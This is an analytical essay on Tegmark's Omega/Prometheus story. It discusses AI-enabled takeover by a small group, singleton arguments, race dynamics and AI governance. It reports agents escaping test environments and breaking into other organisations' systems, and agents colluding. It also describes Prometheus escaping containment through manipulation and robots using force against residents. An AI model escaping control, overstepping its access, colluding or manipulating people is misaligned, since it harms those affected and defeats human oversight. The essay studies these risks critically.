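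Such a case may already have come up. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude broke into those of three other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

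The law may not reach that far, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the law applied. The Omegas would have a stronger argument that it doesn't, because they never offer Prometheus to anyone. A recall would have no effect on a model that isn't on the market. The maximum fine, 3 percent of yearly sales, would cost their media company about $1.1 billion, which it takes in from sales every 11 days.

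The Commission also has few people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. Investigators could demand documents from an Omega company, but 36 people would struggle to trace a worldwide network of shell companies that Prometheus had helped design.

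The United States has focused on computing power. In November 2026, it introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

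The rule would be awkward for the Omegas, though it isn't aimed at them. They build data centres around the world through firms with no visible connection to one another, and a chip supplier would have reason to ask who ultimately owns each one. They could avoid the question once they made their own chips, which takes them up to two years.

American security officials are also taking a direct role in AI policy. On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. These are announcements rather than laws, and governments sometimes loosen their rules. In November 2025,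 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to as late as December 2027.

Governments do act, but slowly. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the Commission sent its questions in October, and a formal investigation may begin five or six months after the disclosure. Officials working at that pace could do nothing about Prometheus's first Friday. But the Alliance needs years of visible growth before it can outspend anyone. For most of that time governments would still have their armies, courts and tax collectors, and some would probably want Prometheus for themselves.

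## Would the outcome be acceptable if the plan worked?

Suppose no government stops the Omegas, Prometheus stays under their control, and the Alliance ends up running the world. Tegmark asks readers whether they would want this to happen or want to prevent it, and suggests discussing the question after dinner.

### The case for the Omegas

By the end of the story, far fewer people are poor, old enemies have little left to fight over, and schools and clinics have improved almost everywhere. Renewable energy has become much cheaper, and politicians are under pressure to take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. Most voters say their lives are getting better. Anyone who judges a political system only by how people's lives go would find it hard to prefer the old one.

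Many people would also lose less freedom than it first seems, because most of the world's population already lives in autocracies. For them, the Omegas would be kinder rulers who build hospitals, replacing rulers they can't easily vote out.

Bostrom made a more general argument for a single world power, or singleton, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Separate states can get stuck in arms races that leave all of them worse off, because none can safely disarm alone. A singleton could stop such a race. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 percent a year, the chance over a century would be about 39 percent. If the Alliance cut the yearly chance to 0.05 percent, the chance over a century would fall to about 5 percent.

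A singleton needn't be uniform or oppressive. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, and he thinks a singleton could contain many groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He also thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. If he's right, people may only be able to choose between better and worse ones.

But Bostrom also wants a singleton to prevent a small group from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. The Omegas are a small group with such a lead. Bostrom notes that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. His argument therefore supports a world government that countries create openly, before anyone has an AI like Prometheus, more than it supports the Omegas' plan.

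### What the voters agreed to

No ballot in the story mentions a world government. The Omegas could point to landslide election wins, but people were voting for national parties that promised things like tax cuts and free trade. The Alliance is officially a nongovernmental organisation, so the public doesn't elect its leaders. People can still vote out their national politicians, but those politicians no longer have much power.

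The Omegas go much further than ordinary campaigns, which also test their messages and groom their candidates. Voters never know everything about the people they elect, and if that or ordinary campaigning were enough to make an election illegitimate, few governments would be legitimate. But a voter who distrusts one of the Omegas' channels may switch to its rival without knowing that the Omegas own both. Voters who discover they were misled can normally correct their mistake at the next election, but by the time the Omegas' voters find out, the next election may not matter.

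One test of legitimacy is whether people would have voted the same way if they had known who was behind the campaign. Suppose a party wins with 60 percent of the vote, but a quarter of its voters would have switched if they had known. With that knowledge, its share would have been 45 percent. The Omegas can't run this test without exposing themselves, so they never find out how they would do.

The Omegas have a reason for secrecy, since governments might try to steal Prometheus. That justifies hiding the code, but it is a much weaker reason to hide who owns a news channel. However, an investigator who discovered the owner might soon discover Prometheus too, so the Omegas can't hold honest elections without endangering the whole plan.

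The favourable polls don't solve this problem. People can judge whether their own clinic has improved, but they learn about the rest of the world largely from Omega news. Even if they are right that life is better, being satisfied with the result doesn't mean they consented to it, just as a patient can be glad that an operation worked and still object that the surgeon never asked permission.

The Omegas could seek consent after taking over by revealing everything, letting independent journalists investigate, and holding a vote on whether to keep the Alliance. A yes vote would give the Alliance some legitimacy if voters had a real alternative. To provide one, national governments would first need enough money and staff to resume their former functions.

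### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what could be wrong even if the Omegas always ruled well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. "Republican" refers to a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic. Pettit compares his view with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin, and the three views differ on whether a contented citizen of the Alliance is free.

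| Theory | What makes a choice unfree | Is the contented citizen free? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something prevents people from doing what they want | Yes |
| Berlin | Someone interferes with any of the options, including unwanted ones | Yes, wherever the Omegas don't interfere |
| Pettit | Someone has the power to interfere at will | No, even if the Omegas never use their power |

Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant getting what you want, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. This is a serious problem for any defence of the Omegas that rests on people's contentment, because the Omegas can use their films, news and courses to change what people want. They could make everyone free in Hobbes's sense by persuading people to want only what the Alliance offers.

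Pettit objects to Berlin that when a doorkeeper can shut any door at will, you get through only because the doorkeeper lets you, even if every door is open. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that the Romans made the same point with the example of a slave who has a gentle master. Americans made a similar complaint about British rule before their revolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes as "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still".

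Pettit also thinks deception reduces people's freedom, because it misleads them about their options. On this view, the Omegas reduce voters' freedom before the Alliance gives anyone an order. People's gratitude doesn't change this, since Pettit thinks an obstacle can make a choice less free even when the person welcomes it.

Non-domination isn't the only thing that matters, and a large enough gain might be worth some loss of it. A parent whose child finally has a doctor might reasonably care more about the doctor than about what the Omegas could do in theory. Someone could also argue that power does no harm if nobody ever abuses it. But to dismiss the danger completely, they would have to be sure that nobody who ever controls Prometheus will abuse it, including people who haven't been born yet.

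Every state has power over its citizens. Under Pettit's theory, that power is acceptable if citizens can control how the state uses it, for example through courts and elections. Being able to leave also helps, but nobody could emigrate if one government ran the whole planet. Tegmark notes that employees can leave most companies, while North Koreans can't leave their country.

### The same power in worse hands

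In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark imagines that the CEO had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's all along and hid them until he was strong enough to act. Or the CEO could start with good intentions and change. Tegmark quotes Lord Acton's 1887 warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

The CEO starts with surveillance. The programmes that Edward Snowden revealed aimed to record all electronic communications for possible later analysis, but Prometheus could understand everything it recorded. It could read every email, listen to every call, watch every security camera and track people by their phones. It could also invent popular gadgets that upload whatever their owners see and hear.

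Next, the government makes everyone wear a "security bracelet", supposedly to fight crime and terrorism and to help in medical emergencies. The bracelet uploads the wearer's location, health and conversations. It punishes minor offences with electric shocks or with drugs that cause pain or paralysis, and it injects a deadly poison if the wearer tries to take it off. The bracelet would also do some good, since Prometheus could disable an attacker until help arrived if it detected an assault.

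As in an AI-enabled coup, no human officers would be left to refuse an order, even one to kill everyone in a particular group. Tegmark concludes that such a state would be "virtually impossible" for people to overthrow. A CEO who didn't care about winning elections could establish such a state faster by releasing a slow-acting disease and supplying the antidote only through the bracelet.

The CEO could do this without seizing any more power. The Omegas already have companies that can make almost any device and an AI that monitors the internet, and no court or parliament can stop them. Their plan relies only on the character of the people in charge to keep the Alliance kind.

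Bostrom explains why this is more dangerous in a singleton than in one country. Other countries can outcompete a badly run state, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. A bad world government has no neighbours to do any of this, and he thinks it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

Even a small risk per leader therefore adds up. Suppose each head of the Alliance has a 90 percent chance of ruling well and serves for 20 years. The chance of ten good leaders in a row, covering two centuries, is about 35 percent. The first bad one could choose every successor. A democracy with the same odds would also get bad leaders, but it could usually remove them after a few years.

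The AI Futures Project is similarly uncertain about how its takeover scenario would turn out. The chief executive in the scenario ends up with a personality cult, while the public enjoys peace, prosperity and better medicine. The group warns that a police state or even genocide is also possible. It writes that the chief executive wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, and both motives give him a reason to keep the government out. The Omegas' CEO could likewise want power and mistake that for wanting to help.

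### Would someone worse do it instead?

The Omegas justify their plan by saying that someone less idealistic will take over the world if they don't. If that is true, people who reject the Omegas may end up with a worse ruler rather than a free world.

Whether this justifies the plan depends on the probability, r, that a rival takes over if the Omegas hold back. Suppose an Omega takeover has a 20 percent chance of ending in tyranny and a rival's takeover has a 50 percent chance. The chance of tyranny if the Omegas hold back is then 0.5r, so going ahead is safer only if r is above 40 percent. Even then, the Omegas should first ask whether they could lower r in some other way, for example by helping governments agree on limits.

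In Tegmark's story, no rival is close, so the Omegas have time to look for alternatives. The threat that justifies a project can also disappear while the work continues. Many Manhattan Project physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was far from building one, but Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left.

The argument becomes dangerous when several teams believe it. Suppose two teams are equally advanced. Safety testing reduces the risk of losing control of the AI from 30 to 10 percent, but a team that tests will lose the race if the other skips it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each team trusts itself completely and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other would abuse its power.

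| Team A | Team B | Chance of a bad outcome, as A sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 37% |
| Skips testing | Tests | 30% |
| Tests | Skips testing | 72% |
| Skips testing | Skips testing | 51% |

Whatever B does, A thinks it is safer to skip testing. B reasons the same way, so neither team tests, and both face what they see as a 51 percent risk instead of 37 percent. If both teams are trustworthy, their suspicion has tripled the real risk, from 10 to 30 percent.

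More trust would change the result. If each team thought the chance that the other would abuse power was below about 44 percent, it would be willing to test as long as the other did too. Teams that work in secret, like the Omegas, give their rivals little reason for that trust.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

The founders of OpenAI used the same argument. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public through co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world.

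Musk was especially worried about DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI's power widely, but they didn't plan to share everything. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous might use its research, and Musk agreed.

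In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. In a September email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

On 20 September 2017, four weeks after *Life 3.0* came out, Sutskever and fellow founder Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would keep absolute control once the company got close to it. They pointed out that he had the same fear about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They thought it was a bad idea to create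 a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create one that wouldn't.

They had doubts about Altman too, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough, and ended the discussions.

OpenAI published these messages to show its side of the dispute, so they may not give the full picture (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

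Fear of one powerful lab had helped create OpenAI. After its founders fell out over control, Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Having more labs may make a dictatorship less likely. Brockman wrote in 2016 that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. But more labs also create more of the competition that tempts teams to skip safety tests. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end.

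Sutskever and Brockman objected to giving anyone that much power, so their objection didn't depend on whether Musk was a good person. In Tegmark's story, nobody objects to the CEO's control of Prometheus, although a member of the Omega Team does object to selling computer games.

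## How have readers used the story?

Tegmark's story can serve as a warning about AI or about the people who own it. In the prelude, a company's leaders take over the world and their AI obeys them. But readers have often treated it as a story about an AI that takes over.

### An introduction to AI risk

As early as September 2017, Nautilus published the story with the subtitle "How AI might take over the world." Magazine readers saw the plan succeed but missed the darker versions of the plot in chapter 4 of the book, which show how Tegmark thought it could go wrong.

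Three months later, on 22 December, Data Skeptic (2017), a podcast about data science and AI, replaced its usual format for the holidays with the story from the audiobook, read by Rob Shapiro. The episode's notes include details of where to buy the book but no opinion on whether the plot could happen.

The book spent two weeks on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction list, Elon Musk recommended it, and Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018. Tegmark wanted readers to discuss which future they would like and invited them to do so on the Future of Life Institute's website. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called this attitude noble but naive, and complained that the site was full of promotional material for the book.

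SuperSummary's study guide for students gives the prelude its own chapter. The guide describes the Omegas as in charge, using Prometheus to get rich and to change the political order by manipulating people through the news.

Tom Johnson, a technical writer near Seattle, chose *Life 3.0* for his AI book club in May 2026. In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, Johnson (2026) compares the Omega story with the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thinks both stories show that an AI would gain power by a subtle economic route, and that people can't foresee their downfall because the AI is too clever.

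That lesson fits Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, in which the AI works against its makers. It also fits a version of the plot in Tegmark's chapter 4, where Prometheus escapes by simulating an employee's dead wife. It fits the prelude less well, because the Omegas plan the takeover before they launch Prometheus, so it surprises the public but not them.

Johnson draws a different lesson in *AI Book Club discussion recording of 'Life 3.0'* (2026). He mentions the Omegas only once, while the group is discussing people with malicious goals. He says that people can use a machine for their own goals even if it never forms any itself. This lesson is much closer to what happens in the prelude.

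Only about three people took part, and they were mostly undecided about the book. One thought it must have been great in 2017, when little of this was happening yet. Johnson found it far-fetched that a superintelligence could rearrange matter however it liked, and thought Tegmark would say more about jobs and the economy if he wrote the book today. The Omegas in the prelude have no such power over matter. Their story also covers some of the economics Johnson wanted, since they sell films, put people out of work and hire them again.

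The story hasn't become standard reading even at Tegmark's university. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), a course on large-scale risks, had one session on advanced AI and another on how surveillance and AI could centralise power. The reading for the second included Bryan Caplan's "The totalitarian threat" and Yuval Noah Harari's "Why technology favors tyranny". The course also recommended fiction, such as *Brave New World* and a novella by Ted Chiang. It didn't list the Omega story, though it would have suited either session. Other courses may use it.

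### What reviewers said

Most reviewers were more interested in the rest of the book. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote in *Nature* that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with the book's premise that decisions people make now may determine whether life spreads through the universe. In *Science*, Haym Hirsh called the book highly readable and pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a more detailed analysis of how today's AI might lead to superhuman AI.

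The science journalist Dan Falk does not mention the story in his Undark article, *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*. He discusses robot judges, biased software and Tegmark's table of possible futures. To explain how a superintelligence could go wrong, he uses Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paper clips and kills people for their atoms. The AI in that example has the wrong goal, whereas the Omegas' AI does what they ask.

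Jordan's *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0* doesn't mention the story either. Jordan finds the book's categories too rigid and complains that it never discusses what being human means, despite its subtitle, *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He also thinks Tegmark is trying to calm people's fears. He himself believes that creations amplify their creators' flaws and strengths, which would describe Prometheus under the Omegas well.

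The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that Tegmark's call for research on controlling superintelligence "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that control will be almost impossible. The story has the same tension, because the Omegas keep Prometheus confined for years in the prelude, and three chapters later Tegmark explains why this probably wouldn't work.

Robin Hanson took the plot's assumptions about speed most seriously in his review. Leonardo Impett attacked the book more broadly in New Left Review, a British left-wing journal. He retells the prelude, calls it an "Asimov-esque tale", and argues that Tegmark tells readers more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, and even less about its role in global capitalism. He also complains that Tegmark ignores the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and accepts no limits except the laws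 of physics.

Impett's main technical objection is to Tegmark's claim that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection." Alan Turing showed that any general-purpose computer can carry out the same computations as any other, given enough time and memory. Tegmark infers from this that intelligence doesn't depend on what a machine is made of or on having a body. Impett replies that the point about bodies doesn't follow. Turing's result concerns which computations a machine can perform, and leaves open whether it could get the knowledge it needs without touching anything. Many researchers, he writes, would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter.

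Prometheus learns from both without an internet connection. Language models have since learned far more from text than Impett's objection would suggest, including how to write software and answer scientific questions. His doubt still applies to the story's batteries, chips and robots, because somebody has to build and test them.

His complaint about capitalism is harder to assess. In his summary, Prometheus itself earns the money, publishes the films, manipulates politics and sets up the world state, and the Omega Team doesn't appear. This makes the prelude look less political than it is. Tegmark's characters hide who owns their companies, undercut rivals with free news and replace public services with corporate charity, so the story is at least partly about capitalism.

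But Tegmark leaves out much of what a critic of capitalism would ask about. The company must have had owners before the Omegas launched Prometheus, and those owners would presumably want a share of the profits. Its other employees earned the money that paid for the research. Neither group makes any demands in the story. The Omegas' power comes almost entirely from having better AI than anyone else, and Tegmark doesn't explore who should own that AI.

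### OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the Omegas

Alan D. Thompson (2023), a writer on AI, reproduces about 6,000 words of the story in *AGI achieved internally*, a web page where readers can choose who plays the Omegas. Prometheus becomes GPT-7 if they choose OpenAI and Gemini 5 if they choose Google DeepMind. A third option restores Tegmark's names. Thompson used GPT-4 to write the code that swaps the names.

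Real names make it clear that the story is about a company. A reader who found the Omegas charming may feel differently when a familiar firm sets up fake accounts and pays bribes. Real names also make the plot less plausible in one respect. Tegmark's company can surprise everyone because few people expect its researchers to succeed, but governments and journalists already watch OpenAI and Google closely.

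Thompson also added notes that compare the plot with real AI. Some of the comparisons are closer than others.

| In the story | Thompson's comparison from 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus earns money on Mechanical Turk | Testers used TaskRabbit, a similar marketplace, in an experiment with GPT-4 | GPT-4 sought help from a worker there and didn't do jobs for pay |
| Prometheus has no internet connection | GPT-4 and other models can use the web | The companies made the opposite choice |
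| Pandora's Box runs one task and then erases everything | GPT-4's data-analysis tool runs each session in its own virtual machine | GPT-4's machine has 16 processor cores and 55 gigabytes of memory, while Pandora's Box is as simple as possible |
| Prometheus makes an original animated film | AI systems generated episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park* | Both used existing shows |
| Characters speak every major language with matching mouths and gestures | ElevenLabs launched automatic dubbing | The dubbing covers voices only |
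| Prometheus designs a course for each student | Khan Academy uses GPT-4 for tutoring | The Omegas' courses are partly meant to change students' politics |

The second row matters most for the story, because the Omegas give up so much to keep Prometheus confined. Real companies connected their models to the internet within a few years of the book's publication, mainly because connected models are more useful. Thompson notes this difference but doesn't say whether it is dangerous.

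Thompson disagrees with Tegmark about narrow AI. Prometheus starts out good at programming and bad at most other things, but he writes that GPT-4 was already general in 2023. That makes a real lab's path look less like the Omegas', since its models learn many skills together instead of mastering AI design first.

Thompson's version also leaves out much of the politics. He cut most of the persuasion campaign, the seven slogans and the landslide elections, but kept a sentence about what "Items 2–6" do to state power without the list it refers to. His version is mainly a story about technology and money that ends with a world government, and it doesn't explain how voters came to accept that government.

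The names he used haven't dated much. He cast GPT-7 as Prometheus, and OpenAI's newest models in late 2026 belong to the GPT-6 family.

### A similar plot without the secret company

Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, published in October 2025, resembles the Omega story in that an idealistic chief executive uses AI to gain enormous power while the public mostly sees progress and prosperity. Kastner credits Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups and doesn't mention Tegmark's story, so there is no evidence that Tegmark's story influenced the scenario.

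Kastner started from a gap in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, which doesn't show what would happen if the leading company's chief executive took control by himself. In one of its endings, AIs escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises the company, and the chief executive becomes one member of a committee that oversees the AI.

Kastner assumes that alignment works, that nobody can reliably check an AI's goals, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power and takes it when he gets the chance. He lets readers decide how dubious the last assumption is. He concedes that alignment may well fail, since safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about it than their colleagues.

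The group's estimates of 2 to 20 percent for a chief executive becoming dictator apply only if AI doesn't take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 percent, for example, the overall chance of such a dictatorship would be 1.4 to 14 percent. These are guesses, and the wide range reflects how much the members disagree. The estimates also cover only one person seizing power. The group says they would be higher if they included small groups, which would cover a team like the Omegas.

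| | Tegmark's story | Kastner's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes power | A CEO and the team he picked | One chief executive |
| What the public knows | Nothing about Prometheus | The company leads the field |
| Competitors | None close behind | American companies three to six months behind, and China |
| The government | Doesn't notice, then loses its functions | Supervises the company and relies on its AI |
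| Source of money | A secret media company, then many other firms | The AI company itself |
| Why the AI should obey | The team keeps it confined | Its training makes it loyal to the chief executive |
| Time | Several years | About a year and a half |
| Result | One power rules the planet | The chief executive controls America's share of the future |

The Omegas intend to take over the world before they switch Prometheus on, whereas Kastner's chief executive founded his company hoping to cure cancer and fix climate change. In July 2027 he starts to worry that the government will push him aside. A month later he secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself, without yet deciding whether or how to use them. This seems more believable than a whole team agreeing on world domination in advance. It also makes the danger harder to spot, because for years there may be no plan to discover.

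Kastner also drops several of the weakest parts of Tegmark's plot. His company is famous, and the government gives it more computing power because it wants to stay ahead of China. His chief executive therefore doesn't need a million dollars a day from Mechanical Turk, 200 million episode sales or a worldwide network of hidden companies. But Kastner's plot needs alignment to work well enough for the AI to stay loyal through each new version, which the Omegas at least try to do without.

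The chief executive's takeover in the scenario is less complete than the Alliance's. China has a weaker superintelligence, and its diplomats negotiate with him over how to divide Earth and space. Kastner thinks the chief executive could take over the whole world only if his AI were far more powerful than China's and he could overcome China's nuclear deterrent. The Omegas would face the same obstacle.

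Kastner warns against basing policy too closely on a single scenario, since a head of state or a small group might seize power instead. The same caution applies to the Omega story, because rules aimed only at secret media empires would not protect against a better-known company that a government already trusts.

### What Tegmark has argued since

*Life 3.0* ends hopefully, with a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California where researchers agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. Johnson finds these somewhat naive and compares them to United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores. He thinks competition between companies and between countries now decides what happens.

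Tegmark has since asked for much stronger measures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 the institute wanted a moratorium on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and public buy-in. Tegmark defended this position in December 2025 in *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?*, a debate with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

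The Omegas wouldn't meet either condition. They consult no outside scientists before launching Prometheus, and the public never hears about it. Tegmark's proposal also addresses their excuse that someone less idealistic will build superintelligence if they don't. If everyone had to wait, no team could use a rival's progress to justify its own. But a country that stopped alone might let another take the lead, a risk the debate also covered.

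Tegmark's main worry in recent interviews is that people will lose control of AI. In 2025 he discussed how to prevent this with the journalist Robert Wright in *How to Not Lose Control of AI*. He also told Epoch TV that year that people were much closer to knowing how to build such AI than how to control it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025).

In an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, Tegmark went further and compared superintelligence to a new species. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) reports his argument that a species can preserve its own complexity and copy itself. He argues that AI can already copy itself, and that intelligent robots could clear land, build factories and produce more robots. Tegmark now expects companies to head towards AI-controlled robot factories,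 which the Omegas reject for fear that Prometheus would break out.

He thinks such robots could harm people without hating them. He imagines them deciding to demolish people's homes to cover California with data centres. If the residents resist, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and justify using force as self-defence. He also asks how people would stay in charge of billions of machines that think faster than they do and share what they learn almost instantly. He thinks those who say people will always be in control haven't explained how.

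Reviewers such as Jordan once found Tegmark reassuring, but a 2026 headline called him a "doomer". It appeared in *Etzioni on AI*, above a column by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) about his debate with Tegmark in a New York Post video. They disagreed over whether it was rogue AI or human error when OpenAI models got out of a test environment that summer. They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

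Tegmark's characters limit access in this way with Pandora's Box, but the only rules that bind them are their own. The story can also be read from either side of the debate. Someone who blames human error would look at the Omegas' decisions, and someone who worries about rogue AI would look at what Prometheus might do if it got out.

Interviewers still introduce Tegmark as the author of the book, as Democracy Now! did in July 2026 before asking him to explain OpenAI's rogue agents. He discussed the subject again in the Future of Life Institute's 13 November podcast episode, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

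Tegmark seems to use the Omega story much less now, though he may still tell it in lectures. It doesn't appear in InternetUA's account of the Keating interview, where he uses the incident at Hugging Face as his example. He says AI agents there found one another, worked together, suspected each other of cheating and got into conflicts. In the prelude, Prometheus works alone, and the conflicts Tegmark describes are between people.
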